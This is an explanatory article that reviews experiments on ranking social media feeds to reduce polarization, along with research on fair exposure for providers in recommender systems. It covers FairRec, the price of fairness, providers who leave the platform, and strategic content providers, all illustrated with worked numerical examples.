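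| Share of posts reshared | 0.46% instead of 0.74% (not significant) | 1.07% instead of 0.52% (not significant) |

Readers were less angry and sad when they saw fewer hostile posts, which benefits users as well as society. They were no calmer or more excited, and the effects on emotions had disappeared by the final survey. The experiment did not directly measure how satisfied people were with their feeds.

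Piccardi and colleagues conclude that any effect on engagement is probably small, but their figures don't quite justify this. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts liked a 16% smaller share of posts than the control group and reshared a 38% smaller share. Participants who saw more hostile posts liked and reshared larger shares than the control group. These differences may be noise, particularly for reshares, which are rare. But they would also be expected if hostile posts attract engagement, and a platform would want a larger experiment before ruling that out.

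### Five algorithms on three platforms

For the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, an experiment reported in March 2026, Stray and colleagues held a competition for better ranking algorithms, chose three winners with the help of expert judges, and added two algorithms of their own. A browser extension then changed what people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit during and after the 2024 US election. The analysis covers 9,386 people.

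| Algorithm | What it did to the feed |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Sorted posts and comments by their bridging scores |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, but subtracted points for divisive rhetoric and toxicity |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defied stereotypes about either party |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value |
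| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum, up to 15% of the feed |

The two algorithms that only reordered posts moved them an average of about 30% of the list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50. A post that defied stereotypes might report that Texas was producing more solar energy than California, or show a well-known conservative supporting a Democrat.

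The extension collected data from September 2024 to February 2025. It left feeds unchanged for at least the first two weeks after a participant joined, and the algorithms started on different dates. By the final survey in January, participants had been using their new feeds for three to four months. The control group's posts went through the same server and came back in their original order, so both groups had the same delay.

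Averaged over all five algorithms, an index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The index combines the thermometer ratings with questions about how comfortable people would be having friends from each party. The thermometer gap alone fell by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40, but this was significant only at the 10% level. Stray and colleagues estimate that a drop of that size would undo about two and a half years of rising polarization in the United States.

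They also describe the 1.5 degrees as similar to the 2.1 degrees in Piccardi's experiment. But Piccardi's figure measures warmth towards the other party, while theirs measures the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. Roughly half of the fall in that gap came from people cooling towards their own party, so warmth towards the other party rose less than the comparison suggests.

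People's trust in others rose slightly. The algorithms had no clear average effect on well-being, empathy with the other side, support for political violence or knowledge of the news.

The researchers asked users whether, in the past two weeks on each platform, they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen something "bad for the world". An index of user experience based on the answers fell by 0.038 standard deviations. The table gives the results by algorithm, and asterisks mark those significant at the 5% level.

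| Algorithm | Polarization, in SD | Reported experience, in SD | Facebook, minutes per day | X, minutes per day | Reddit, minutes per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
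| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Reported overall effect | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

The changes in minutes are small partly because the averages include people who hardly used a platform. In the browser, participants typically spent about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit, so overall time spent fell by roughly 7% on Facebook, rose by 11% on X and fell by 11% on Reddit.

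The overall figures for time are odd, though, because they are almost identical to those that Stray and colleagues report for the two Uprank Bridging algorithms combined. A simple average of all five algorithms would be about −0.29 minutes on Facebook, +0.13 on X and −0.12 on Reddit. The overall increase on X may therefore reflect mainly those two algorithms, and it doesn't apply to Diverse Approval, which reduced time on X by about a sixth.

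It is also unclear whether people would spend more time on X if it alone made such a change. The experiment changed feeds on all three platforms at once, and people may have moved to X from Facebook and Reddit. Among participants who had not used X before the experiment, time on Facebook barely changed, which fits this explanation. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team says in its summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, that it doesn't know the reason for the pattern.

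### What users lost

Some of the algorithms roughly fit the paper's subtitle, which describes less polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement", but similar engagement doesn't mean that users were just as satisfied. The evidence that the algorithms made people's experience worse is statistically stronger than the evidence that they reduced polarization. Experience worsened by about 0.05 standard deviations among Democrats, compared with 0.015 among everyone else.

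Engagement would have been a misleading guide to users' experience. Challenging Stereotypes increased time on X and the total number of likes, shares and similar actions across the three platforms, but people reported a worse experience. Diverse Approval reduced both measures, with no clear effect on reported experience.

Add News and Challenging Stereotypes account for most of the average loss. Both added posts from accounts users didn't follow. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be depressing, that people may dislike posts that contradict their beliefs, and that the new posts may have replaced ones users valued. The last explanation fits Challenging Stereotypes better than Add News, which didn't remove any posts and only pushed others further down.

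Some of the loss may have come from problems that a platform could fix. The team did not have time to test its algorithms on users and improve them before the experiment. The software that labelled new posts for Challenging Stereotypes also broke down around 12 January, so people received posts more than three days old during most of the final survey period.

The index is an imperfect measure of satisfaction, too. Someone who reads about a massacre in a good newspaper may answer that they have seen something bad for the world, and still be glad to have read the article. A fall in the index could therefore mean either that people disliked the feed or that it showed them more bad news.

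The Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic algorithm seems to have had the best result for both society and users. It reduced polarization by 0.042 standard deviations with no statistically significant loss of reported experience. The estimated effect on experience was −0.016, with a standard error of 0.019 and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.053 to +0.021, so users' experience may have improved slightly or worsened by more than the average for all five algorithms.

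To show that any loss to users is negligible, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a loss they would accept and then show that the interval excludes a larger one. If the limit were 0.03 standard deviations, this algorithm would not pass, even though it might be harmless. A larger experiment would narrow the interval.

The team acknowledges that it also had too little data to distinguish the algorithms' effects on polarization. Five algorithms and eight survey outcomes make 40 comparisons, and about two would be expected to be significant at the 5% level by chance alone. The polarization results for the two most successful algorithms are only just significant at that level, so they need to be replicated.

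For Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, the confidence interval for well-being excludes a fall of more than about 0.05 standard deviations. The experiment that hid toxic posts altogether increased symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations. The two experiments used different questionnaires, but the contrast is some reason to think that demoting unpleasant posts is safer than hiding them.

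### Who took part

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge covered only people who used Chrome on a computer, and it did not change the feeds on their phones. If they did most of their scrolling on their phones, the experiment would underestimate the effects, both good and bad, of changing the whole feed. As in the toxicity experiments, participants' friends kept their old feeds, so the results leave out any change in what people write. If a platform changed everyone's feed, even politicians and journalists might write more constructively to reach a larger audience.

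The participants were also unusually patient. They were willing to keep an extension for months, so they may also be more tolerant of a feed they don't much like. More than 250,000 people started the screening survey, 17,095 installed the extension, and only 3,739 answered the final survey. The researchers excluded anyone who removed the extension within a week, but those people can't have been reacting to a new algorithm, because the algorithms had not started yet. The rate of later departures was similar in every group, so the comparison between groups is probably fair.

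### Adding more varied news

The results for Add News are especially useful because X's algorithm shows people little news. Gauthier and colleagues found that news outlets supplied about 27% of the posts in participants' chronological feeds but only 11% in their algorithmic feeds. The shares of liberal and conservative outlets each fell by more than half.

Add News collected posts from outlets that the rating organisations NewsGuard and Ad Fontes considered reliable. A quarter of the collected posts came from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones. To choose posts for each user, it sampled 50 posts from the user's recent feed, found the news posts most similar to each, and favoured those that came up most often.

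This last step did nothing to preserve the political balance. A user whose feed was full of gun rights posts might have received mostly right-leaning articles on the subject, even though the whole collection was balanced. A test of news diversity should therefore measure what each user sees, as in the example of the user whose mix was 35% away from the target.

Even so, polarization fell by 0.044 standard deviations. In Levy's 2021 experiment, asking Facebook users to subscribe to outlets from the other side of politics had reduced it by 0.03. The similar results suggest more varied news can slightly reduce polarization, whether users subscribe to it themselves or an algorithm inserts it. But other studies have found that news from one's own side can increase polarization.

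More surprisingly, people who saw the extra news did no better on a quiz about telling real headlines from false ones. The quiz had only five headlines in each survey, so it may have missed some of what people learned. But there is no evidence that the extra news informed users, and their experience became worse.

A newspaper that diversifies its own recommendations might fare better. Its readers have come for news, so a more varied selection replaces one article with another instead of displacing friends' posts. The newspaper would need to run its own test, because the effect on users of adding news to a social media feed is a poor guide to the effect of varying the articles on a news site.

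### A feed that people enjoyed more

Brady and colleagues reached a more encouraging conclusion about users. They recruited 2,000 US Bluesky users and randomly assigned each to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds, so the researchers did not need a browser extension to rearrange another company's rankings.

One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another was chronological. The third, which the researchers called "diversified extremity", also used predicted engagement but adjusted the scores of posts about politics and social issues. It lowered the score of such a post if the post was likely to be toxic or if its author had posted more than five times in 24 hours, and raised it if the post was likely to be constructive. The Blender post with swearing would have kept its score because it had nothing to do with politics.

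The adjustments could be very mild. In a pilot, a purely toxic post lost 3.5% of its score and a purely constructive one gained 2%. This was enough to reduce the toxic share of the top 250 posts from 4.3% in the engagement feed to 2.8%, close to the 2.9% among Bluesky posts in general.

Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), an article from the business school where several of the researchers work, says that the new feed only demoted the most prolific accounts and did not moderate content. This contradicts the scoring formula, which penalises toxicity directly. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from demoting prolific users and how much from penalising toxic content.

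In the main experiment, people with the engagement feed saw 57% more political posts after the election than people with the chronological feed. They also thought their network was more hostile to the other party, and were worse at judging what others considered acceptable. The diversified feed contained less toxic content and moral outrage than the engagement feed, and people who used it judged more accurately what others considered acceptable.

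The university's two accounts disagree about how people with the engagement feed misjudged others' views of toxic posts. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that they underestimated how inappropriate others found the posts, while Kellogg Insight reports that they thought others were less tolerant than they really were. Kellogg's version seems more likely, because both accounts call the result a surprise and the researchers had expected toxic feeds to make abuse look acceptable. Brady suggests that people noticed the arguments that toxic posts start and took them as a sign of disapproval.

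After the election, people with the diversified feed enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. The survey asked whether they enjoyed using it, found it positive and fulfilling, looked forward to using it, and intended to continue after the study. These questions come much closer to measuring user satisfaction than anything in Piccardi's experiment. However, the researchers had listed enjoyment as an exploratory outcome, not as one of the main predictions they set out to test.

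This finding may seem to contradict the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, but the two studies made different comparisons.

| | Prosocial Ranking Challenge | Brady and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison feed | The platforms' own feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit | An engagement feed built by the researchers |
| What users could do | Visit as much or as little as they liked | Had to log in twice a day and interact three times a week |
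| Survey questions | Good and bad experiences in the past two weeks | Enjoyment and intention to keep using the platform |
| Result for users | Slightly worse experience on average | More enjoyment than with the engagement feed after the election |

The comparison feed is probably the most important difference. Facebook and X have spent years tuning their algorithms with data from huge numbers of users. Brady's team built an engagement feed for one study, mainly by finding popular posts similar to those a user had liked. That feed would be easier to outdo on user enjoyment than one people already choose to use every day. Bluesky normally shows people a chronological feed, so the engagement feed was also a change from what many participants were used to.

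The result is still evidence that a feed can contain less outrage without people enjoying it less, but it doesn't show that Facebook or X could make the same change without disappointing anyone. Kellogg Insight quotes Brady as saying that the new algorithm did not lose people through boredom, but participants had agreed to log in every day, so bored users had a reason to stay. Bluesky's users also lean left and might have different tastes from people on other platforms.

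Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are now building tools for similar feeds on Bluesky, where anyone will be able to choose one. This will show whether some people want such feeds. But those who choose a calmer feed are the most likely to enjoy it, so their satisfaction will be weak evidence of how everyone else would react if a platform made it the default.

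## Giving providers a fair share of attention, and the cost to users

Any change to a ranking moves some providers up and others down. An algorithm that demotes angry posts takes attention away from the people who write them, even though that isn't its purpose. A platform can also redistribute attention deliberately, for example so that employers notice good job applicants who rank just below slightly better ones. Users may then see items that suit them a little less. How much they lose depends mainly on what the platform counts as a fair share and how much its users' tastes differ, and in the long run also on how providers respond.

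### Exposure

People pay more attention to the top of a list than to the bottom. Exposure is the share of user attention that an item or provider can expect from its places in the rankings. Researchers often assume that attention falls with rank as follows:

attention = 1 / log₂(rank + 1)

This gives 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.5 for third and 0.36 for sixth. If the order varies, an item's exposure is its average over the places it may occupy. An item that comes first half the time and third the other half has an exposure of 0.75.

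In *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, Singh and Joachims (2018) imagine a website that ranks six software engineers for employers, who are the users. Three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women have scores of 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. A score of 0.77 means that 77% of employers would find the applicant relevant. Sorting by relevance puts every man above every woman, so the men's average exposure is 0.71 and the women's is 0.39. The women are about 4% less relevant on average but get 45% less exposure. The paper's text gives the gap as 30%, but its formula gives 45%. Prejudice among 3% of employers could account for the whole difference in relevance, so the women may not be worse engineers.

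The formula is only a convention. A platform can measure attention on its own pages by experiment, and may find that it depends on more than rank. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) cites evidence that items which look different from their neighbours draw more attention than their position would predict. A ranking that is fair according to the formula could therefore favour a seller with an unusually bright photo.

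### Popularity bias

Recommender systems tend to show popular items disproportionately often, which researchers call popularity bias. *A Survey on Multisided Fairness in Recommender Systems*, by Shafiloo, Stratigi and Stefanidis, describes it as a feedback loop. Popular items get more clicks and ratings, so the system can estimate their appeal more accurately. It then recommends them more, which generates still more data. A new song that would please the same listeners as a popular one may stay obscure because too few people have heard it.

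In *FairRec*, Patro, Biswas and colleagues (2020) measured how unequal exposure becomes when each user is shown the 20 items with the highest predicted relevance. In a simulation with data from the music site Last.fm, the less exposed half of the artists got 11% of the total exposure. For 855 New York businesses listed on Google Local, the less exposed half got 5% when a model learned users' tastes from their ratings, but 32% when the score was a business's average rating divided by its distance from the user. The businesses and users were the same in both cases, so much of the inequality came from the scoring method.

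In *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024) built a prototype recommender for scientific preprints. On average, more than 47% of papers had less than a 0.0001% chance of being recommended to any user, even when there were as many users as papers.

A restaurant may get little attention because its food is bad, so unequal exposure isn't always unfair. To decide whether it has treated a provider unfairly, a platform needs a rule for how much exposure each provider should get.

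### What counts as a fair share

The three most common rules have very different effects on the six engineers.

| Rule | Requirement | Effect on the engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Equal exposure | Each group has the same average exposure | Women get as much attention as men |
| Exposure in proportion to merit | Each group's exposure is proportional to its average relevance | Women get 4% less attention than men, instead of 45% less |
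| Guaranteed minimum | No provider falls below a set level | A minimum of 0.35 changes nothing, but a minimum of 0.5 makes the site vary the order |

Equal exposure is the easiest rule to check, but it ignores how useful the items are. The merit rule accounts for usefulness, but it relies on relevance scores that may themselves be biased. If prejudiced employers have lowered the women's scores by 4%, the merit rule will pass on that 4% reduction but won't magnify it to 45%.

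Patro and colleagues prefer a guaranteed minimum of exposure for each provider, which they compare to a minimum wage. They argue that giving every provider the same exposure could make recommendations much worse and leave providers little reason to improve. With a minimum, good providers can still get more exposure than others. The effect depends almost entirely on how high the platform sets the minimum.

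Singh and Joachims doubt that any single rule suits every use. Someone looking for a library book doesn't need the library to be fair to the other books, whereas a ranking of job applicants affects people's careers. They also consider a version of the merit rule that makes each group's click rate, rather than its exposure, proportional to its average relevance. If everyone within a group is equally relevant, this is the same as equal exposure, because more relevant applicants already get more clicks from the same exposure.

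Exposure is also only a means to an end for most providers. A band may get plenty of it from listeners who skip the song, or from people who are already fans. The audience-building measure that Burke and colleagues propose for musicians is meant to detect both problems. Its formula is

m = n / |A|

where n is the number of newcomers who finish a recommended song and |A| is the size of the artist's existing audience. Two bands with the same exposure and equally large audiences will have very different scores if one reaches only its fans and the other reaches receptive strangers. A platform could also compare the scores of different kinds of artists to see whether it helps some of them more than others. Burke and colleagues offer the formula as a hypothetical example and have not tested it. A real platform would also have to decide how many plays make someone part of the audience.

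### Varying the order

No fixed order can give almost equal applicants almost equal attention, because somebody has to come first. Singh and Joachims therefore let the order vary from one employer to the next. Their method chooses the probability Pᵢⱼ that applicant i appears in place j, and finds the probabilities that maximise

Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢ Pᵢⱼ vⱼ

where uᵢ is the applicant's relevance and vⱼ is the attention that place j receives. Each applicant's probabilities must add up to 1, and so must the probabilities for each place. The fairness rule is one more constraint. For equal exposure, it says that the men's average exposure minus the women's must be zero.

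Six applicants can appear in 720 different orders, and the number grows very quickly as the list gets longer. The method doesn't need to check each order because the objective and constraints are linear in the probabilities, so standard linear programming software can find the best solution quickly. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem guarantees that some mixture of ordinary rankings has exactly these probabilities. For the six engineers under equal exposure, a mixture of two rankings is enough. The site picks one of them at random for each employer, and can show that employer the same one if they repeat the search.

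The result is fair only on average. If just one employer searches, some applicants will still end up at the bottom. A rule about groups can also leave large differences within them, so one woman could get most of the women's exposure. The method can treat each person as a separate group, but that requires more constraints.

Sometimes no solution exists. With three people in each group, even putting one group in the top three places gives it only 1.8 times the exposure of the other, so if the men were twice as relevant as the women, no ranking could give them twice the exposure. Adding more applicants to the list can solve this. The method also assumes that everyone's true relevance is known, but in practice the site has only estimates.

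### Guaranteeing a minimum

Patro and colleagues designed their algorithm, FairRec, to guarantee each provider a minimum number of appearances in users' lists while sharing any loss of relevance fairly among users. If there are m users, n providers with one item each, and k recommendations per user, the lists have mk places in total, so the highest minimum possible for every provider is mk/n, rounded down. With 11,172 users, 855 businesses and 20 recommendations per user, the Google Local businesses could each appear in at least 261 lists.

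FairRec makes 261 copies of each business's entry. Users then take turns receiving the most relevant business that has copies left and isn't already on their list, until the copies run out or a user has nothing left to choose from. If any lists are incomplete, the algorithm fills them with each user's best remaining businesses, with no limit on copies.

Patro and colleagues prove that every provider appears in at least one list, and that at least n − k of them receive the full minimum. On Google Local, that means at least 835 of the 855 businesses. The proof assumes that there are more providers than places in one list, but no more than places in all the lists combined. *Towards Fair Recommendation in Two-Sided Platforms* (2022) extends the guarantee to platforms that choose a lower minimum.

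The algorithm guarantees that no user would prefer another user's list to their own once the best item was removed from the other list. Economists call this "envy-freeness up to one item". It prevents the algorithm from giving all the unpopular items to a few people. But it doesn't limit how much users lose overall, since equally bad lists would also satisfy it.

In simulations, users' predicted utility was almost as high as with ordinary lists, and the average provider lost at most 20% of its exposure. Raising the minimum made exposure more equal but lowered the average user's utility and took more exposure from the most popular providers.

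The guarantee can also be very small. The Last.fm data contain 17,632 artists but only 1,892 users, so with 20 recommendations per user, each artist is guaranteed a place in only two users' lists. FairRec assumes that users pay equal attention to every place in a list. On a real page, a provider could appear in 261 lists and still get little attention if it was always in last place.

### The price of fairness

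The price of fairness is the share of total user utility lost when a fairness requirement is imposed:

price of fairness = (U − U_fair) / U

Here U is users' total utility under the ranking that is best for them, and U_fair is their total utility under the best ranking that meets the requirement. In the job example, equal exposure reduces the value of the ranking to employers from 3.8193 to 3.8031, a loss of about 0.4%. The loss is small because the applicants are almost equally relevant. Singh and Joachims also consider the same men alongside women with relevance scores of only 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. Equal exposure would require the same mixture of rankings, but the loss would be more than 20%.

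Greenwood and colleagues use "price of fairness" differently, to mean the loss to the worst-off user. That loss can be large even when users as a whole lose very little. In their model, each user receives one recommendation, and a good match is worth the same to the user and the item. An item's score is the utility it receives as a share of what it would get if every user saw it. The strictest fairness requirement makes the lowest score as high as possible.

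Suppose a site has two papers to recommend. Half the readers value the first paper at 0.9 and the second at 0.1, and the other half have the opposite tastes. If every reader gets their favourite, each paper receives 90% of the utility it would get from being shown to everybody, so the site can treat the papers fairly without making any reader worse off. Now suppose all the readers value the first paper at 0.9 and the second at 0.1. To treat the papers equally, the site must show each half the time, which lowers every reader's expected utility from 0.9 to 0.5, a loss of 44%.

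Greenwood and colleagues prove a more general version of this for any number of items and two types of users with opposite preferences. The worst-off user's loss is smallest when the two types are equally common, and it grows as either type becomes more common than the other. They conclude that a platform should apply a fairness rule to all its users together instead of separately within groups that have similar tastes. For instance, guaranteeing exposure to every jazz musician may make recommendations only slightly worse for users if the rule applies across a whole music service, but much worse if the exposure has to come only from recommendations to fans of one famous trumpeter.

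Fairness can be much more expensive for new users, whose tastes the platform doesn't know. Imagine three papers and two kinds of readers.

| | Paper X | Paper Y | Paper Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First kind of reader | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Second kind of reader | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Platform's guess for a new reader | 0.505 | 0.1 | 0.505 |

The platform guesses that a new reader has average tastes. Without a fairness rule, it would show the newcomer X or Z and be right about half the time. A fairness rule requires it to find readers for Y, which is nobody's favourite. A known reader who is shown Y loses 90% of their best possible utility. For a newcomer, the estimated loss is only 80%, so the platform shows Y to newcomers first. But every newcomer actually belongs to one of the two kinds of reader and also loses 90%. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the worst-off user loses at most half of the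 achievable utility to wrong guesses without the fairness rule, but can lose almost all of it with the rule. Trying to protect the worst-off user doesn't help, because the platform is relying on the wrong preferences.

They checked both results with their preprint recommender, which scored new computer science papers by how closely the text matched each researcher's earlier work. In samples of about 500 researchers and 200 papers, the worst-off researcher lost little on average as long as the minimum guaranteed to each paper was no more than 90% of the highest achievable. Above 90%, the loss rose steeply. The loss also tended to be larger in groups of researchers with similar interests, as the theory predicts.

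The researchers then treated 10% of the users as newcomers. These users were served badly even without a fairness rule, and on average the rule didn't increase the loss from guessing their tastes. This suggests that the theorem describes a worst case that may be uncommon, although the rule did so little harm partly because the newcomers were already served badly.

The results assume that users and items benefit equally from a match. Greenwood and colleagues expect users to lose more, possibly without limit, if the interests of users and items diverge. Farastu and colleagues, whose work Greenwood and colleagues discuss, argue that the burden of fairness falls mostly on users with flexible preferences, because showing them something unusual seems to do little harm. A user who realised this could get better recommendations by pretending to be fussy.

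### From simulations to live tests

The results from FairRec and the preprint recommender come from simulations. The researchers predicted what people would like from ratings, play counts or their own publications, and calculated what a fairer system would have recommended, but nobody received those recommendations. If a system underrates obscure items because it has little data on them, a simulation based on its predictions will exaggerate what users lose when a fairer system ranks those items higher. Overrating them would have the opposite effect.

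Spotify and LinkedIn were early to work on the problem. In *Towards a Fair Marketplace*, Mehrotra, McInerney and colleagues (2018) studied the trade-off for Spotify through counterfactual evaluation, which estimates from records of past recommendations how a different policy would have performed. They proposed adjusting recommendations to each listener's tolerance for "fair content". This should reduce the satisfaction lost to fairness, but it could also leave the most tolerant listeners bearing that loss, as Farastu and colleagues warn. In 2019, Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi described a fairness-aware ranking for LinkedIn's talent search. Patro and colleagues cite it as an example of a platform voluntarily promoting equal opportunity for men and women.

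Provider fairness is harder to test live than an ordinary feed change. In a normal experiment, both groups of users see items from every provider, so no group of providers experiences only the new ranking.

*Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) describes an experiment on a live platform that divides both users and creators into groups, so that it can measure effects on creators. It tests DualRec, which chooses 200 users to see each new item and takes up 2% of all exposures, leaving the rest to the ordinary recommender. The initial audience gives the ordinary recommender data that may help it find more viewers for the item. The platform therefore also counts how many items reach an audience much larger than 200. A rise in that number would mean the ordinary recommender is finding good new items more often.

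The main measure of success for creators is how many of them are active each day. For users, the platform tracks daily visitors and watch time and requires that neither falls. Both measure engagement, so a successful test would not establish that users were just as satisfied. Still, the programme is limited to 2% of exposures, which keeps the direct loss to users small. If every place in the feed were equally valuable and users got nothing from DualRec's choices, they would lose about 2% of their utility. The comparison group's recommender also had methods for helping items with little exposure, so the test measures only what DualRec adds to those methods.

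*The Price of Isolation* (2026) examines how engagement falls when an experiment isolates a group of viewers and creators from the rest of a platform. If the group contains a tenth of each, its viewers have far fewer creators to choose from and engage less. The paper shows that creators lose the same share of engagement on average as viewers do, because every view involves one of each. A 5% drop in viewing therefore means a 5% average loss for creators, though this average doesn't show which creators lose most. Because isolation itself lowers engagement, researchers should compare the new ranking with the old one in an equally small, isolated group. Comparing it with the rest of the platform would make the new ranking look worse than it is.

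### When providers leave

Fairness to providers may benefit users too, if it keeps useful providers on the platform. Abdollahpouri and colleagues point out that providers who are never recommended may lose interest, and that marketplaces such as Etsy, where individuals sell crafts, may be particularly sensitive to this. Airbnb has offered new hosts a minimum earnings guarantee to attract them.

In *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems*, Mladenov, Creager and colleagues (2020) study a model in which providers leave for good if they get too little engagement. Their simplest example has six users and three providers, and each provider needs two users per period to stay. The first provider is the best match for three users, the second for two and the third for one. A system that always recommends the best match sends the third provider only one user, so that provider leaves.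 The user who preferred it then gets nothing of value from the other two.

The system can prevent this by moving two users to their second choices. One moves from the first provider to the second, and the other moves from the second to the third. Both are almost indifferent between their two options. If the change lowers each one's utility by 0.2 units, the totals for all six users are as follows.

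| Policy | First period | Each later period | Providers who stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always recommend the best match | 10.2 | 8.2 | 2 |
| Move two nearly indifferent users | 9.8 | 9.8 | 3 |
| Move one user to a very poor match | 9.1 | 9.1 | 3 |

Supporting the third provider makes users slightly worse off at first but better off in total from the second period on. In the last row, all three providers survive, but one user gets nothing of value and the total is lower, so it matters who provides the support.

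Even the best policy for users as a whole can leave some of them worse off. In another example, keeping a provider on the platform gains nine users 0.1 each but loses one user 0.8, so total utility rises by 0.1. The method can also give weight to the largest individual loss, though this lowers total utility somewhat.

Mladenov and colleagues tested the idea in larger simulations. In one with a few popular topics and many niche ones, 42.0 providers survived on average, compared with 34.4 when the system always recommended the best match. Users' average welfare rose from −5.68 to −3.40 on a scale where 0 is the maximum. In simulations based on film ratings and Twitter follower data, more providers also survived and average utility increased, although it fell for some of the users who had been best off. Keeping niche providers was easier when users gained less from each additional recommendation,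 because someone who has already seen several good matches loses little by accepting a weaker one.

The model makes the strong assumptions that the platform knows what users like and how much engagement each provider needs. It also assumes that no new providers arrive to replace those who leave, and that the remaining ones never change what they offer. If a new band replaced every band that gave up, there would be much less reason to support struggling ones.

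This argument also protects providers only as far as users need them. A minimum share of exposure for everyone protects other providers too, as an example in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) shows. One of three creators appeals to a small group of users and gets 4.8% of the exposure. Under the paper's formula, creators are unlikely to stay if they get much less than 10%, so this one has about a 0.5% chance of staying. With 12% of the exposure, the chance would be 88%. A minimum above 10% therefore makes recommendations somewhat worse for users now but leaves the small group much better off later. The same minimum also protects a third creator, whose work has little value for anyone. A platform that only wants to help its users would let that creator leave, but one that thinks every creator has a right to be seen would not.

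### When providers change their items

Providers can also respond by changing what they offer. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers* (Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz, 2018) gives an example with three users and two providers, whom we'll call Ann and Bob. Ann can offer either of two items, while Bob has only one. The table shows how much each item would satisfy each user, from 0 to 1.

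| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's first item | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Ann's second item | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Bob's item | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The platform shows each user whichever available item satisfies them more. If Ann offers the second item, only user 3 will see it, and the users' total satisfaction will be 2.6. If she offers the first, users 2 and 3 will see it, but the total will be 2.0. Ann wants as many people as possible to see her work, so she offers the first item. Each user still sees the best item available, but users are worse off in total because the ranking rule gives Ann a reason to offer the first item instead of the second.

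Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz prove that no recommendation rule can be both fair and stable if it must show every user an item every time. A fair rule never shows users an item they get nothing from, and it gives equally satisfying items an equal chance of being shown. It gives the most satisfying item a better chance than any less satisfying one, and its probabilities for one user don't depend on which other users are present. A rule is stable if, whatever the users' tastes and the available items, the providers can reach a point where none of them would gain by being the only one to switch items.

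The proof uses a game like rock, paper, scissors. There are three items and three users, and each item strongly satisfies one user, mildly satisfies another and doesn't satisfy the third. If the platform always shows each user the more satisfying item, the first item beats the second with two of the three users, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. Whatever one provider offers, the other can do better by switching, so neither ever settles on an item. The only way to stop this is to choose between the two providers' items at random, which is unfair to the more satisfying one.

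Their solution is for the platform to draw a random number between 0 and 1 and show nothing if the number is higher than the user's satisfaction with every item. Otherwise, it picks at random among the items that satisfy the user at least that much. If Ann offers her second item, user 1 has a 40% chance of seeing it, a 50% chance of seeing Bob's and a 10% chance of seeing neither. Ann can now expect 1.6 displays from the second item and 0.7 from the first, so she offers the second, which satisfies users more. The users' expected satisfaction rises from 2.0 to 2.145. It is still below 2.6, because the platform sometimes shows them nothing or the less satisfying item.

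Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz call this rule the Shapley mediator, after a method of dividing a group's earnings according to what each member contributes. They prove that it is the only fair and stable rule that shows something with a probability equal to the user's satisfaction with the best item. In the worst case, though, strategic behaviour can still reduce users' utility by an unlimited factor, as it can when the platform always shows the best item. If users are perfectly happy to see nothing, as they may be when the items are advertisements in a navigation app, they get at least a quarter of the best possible utility under the Shapley mediator.

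The impossibility result shows that no fair rule that always shows something can guarantee stability in every case, though a particular platform using such a rule may still be stable. The model has only one slot to fill, and it assumes that the platform knows how satisfied each user would be and that providers care only about how often their items appear. Showing nothing is a natural option for an advertising slot, but much less so for a playlist.

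Fairness rules can also create new incentives. If a platform guarantees every item some exposure, a musician could get more by uploading several versions of the same song. Guaranteeing exposure to each provider instead avoids this problem, unless providers open extra accounts.

Providers can exploit a rule more easily if they know how it works. Burke and colleagues note that a web search for "YouTube algorithm" finds thousands of pages from firms and others offering advice on influencing it. If a streaming service told musicians their audience-building scores, a band could see whether the system was helping it reach new listeners. But a less honest band could use the same information to check whether fake accounts were raising its score. Researchers have not yet worked out how to give providers this information without helping them manipulate the system.

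## Methods for combining competing interests in one ranking

A platform may want to please its users, give providers a fair share of exposure and make money, but it has to combine these aims into a single ranking for each user. Different methods can produce very different rankings from the same facts, so it helps to try them all on one small example.

### Two providers and 100 users

A hypothetical platform has 100 users and two providers, A and B, and shows each user one item. Every user would be more satisfied with A's item, though some only slightly.

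| | Satisfaction with A | Satisfaction with B | Loss from seeing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 users who strongly prefer A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 40 flexible users | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

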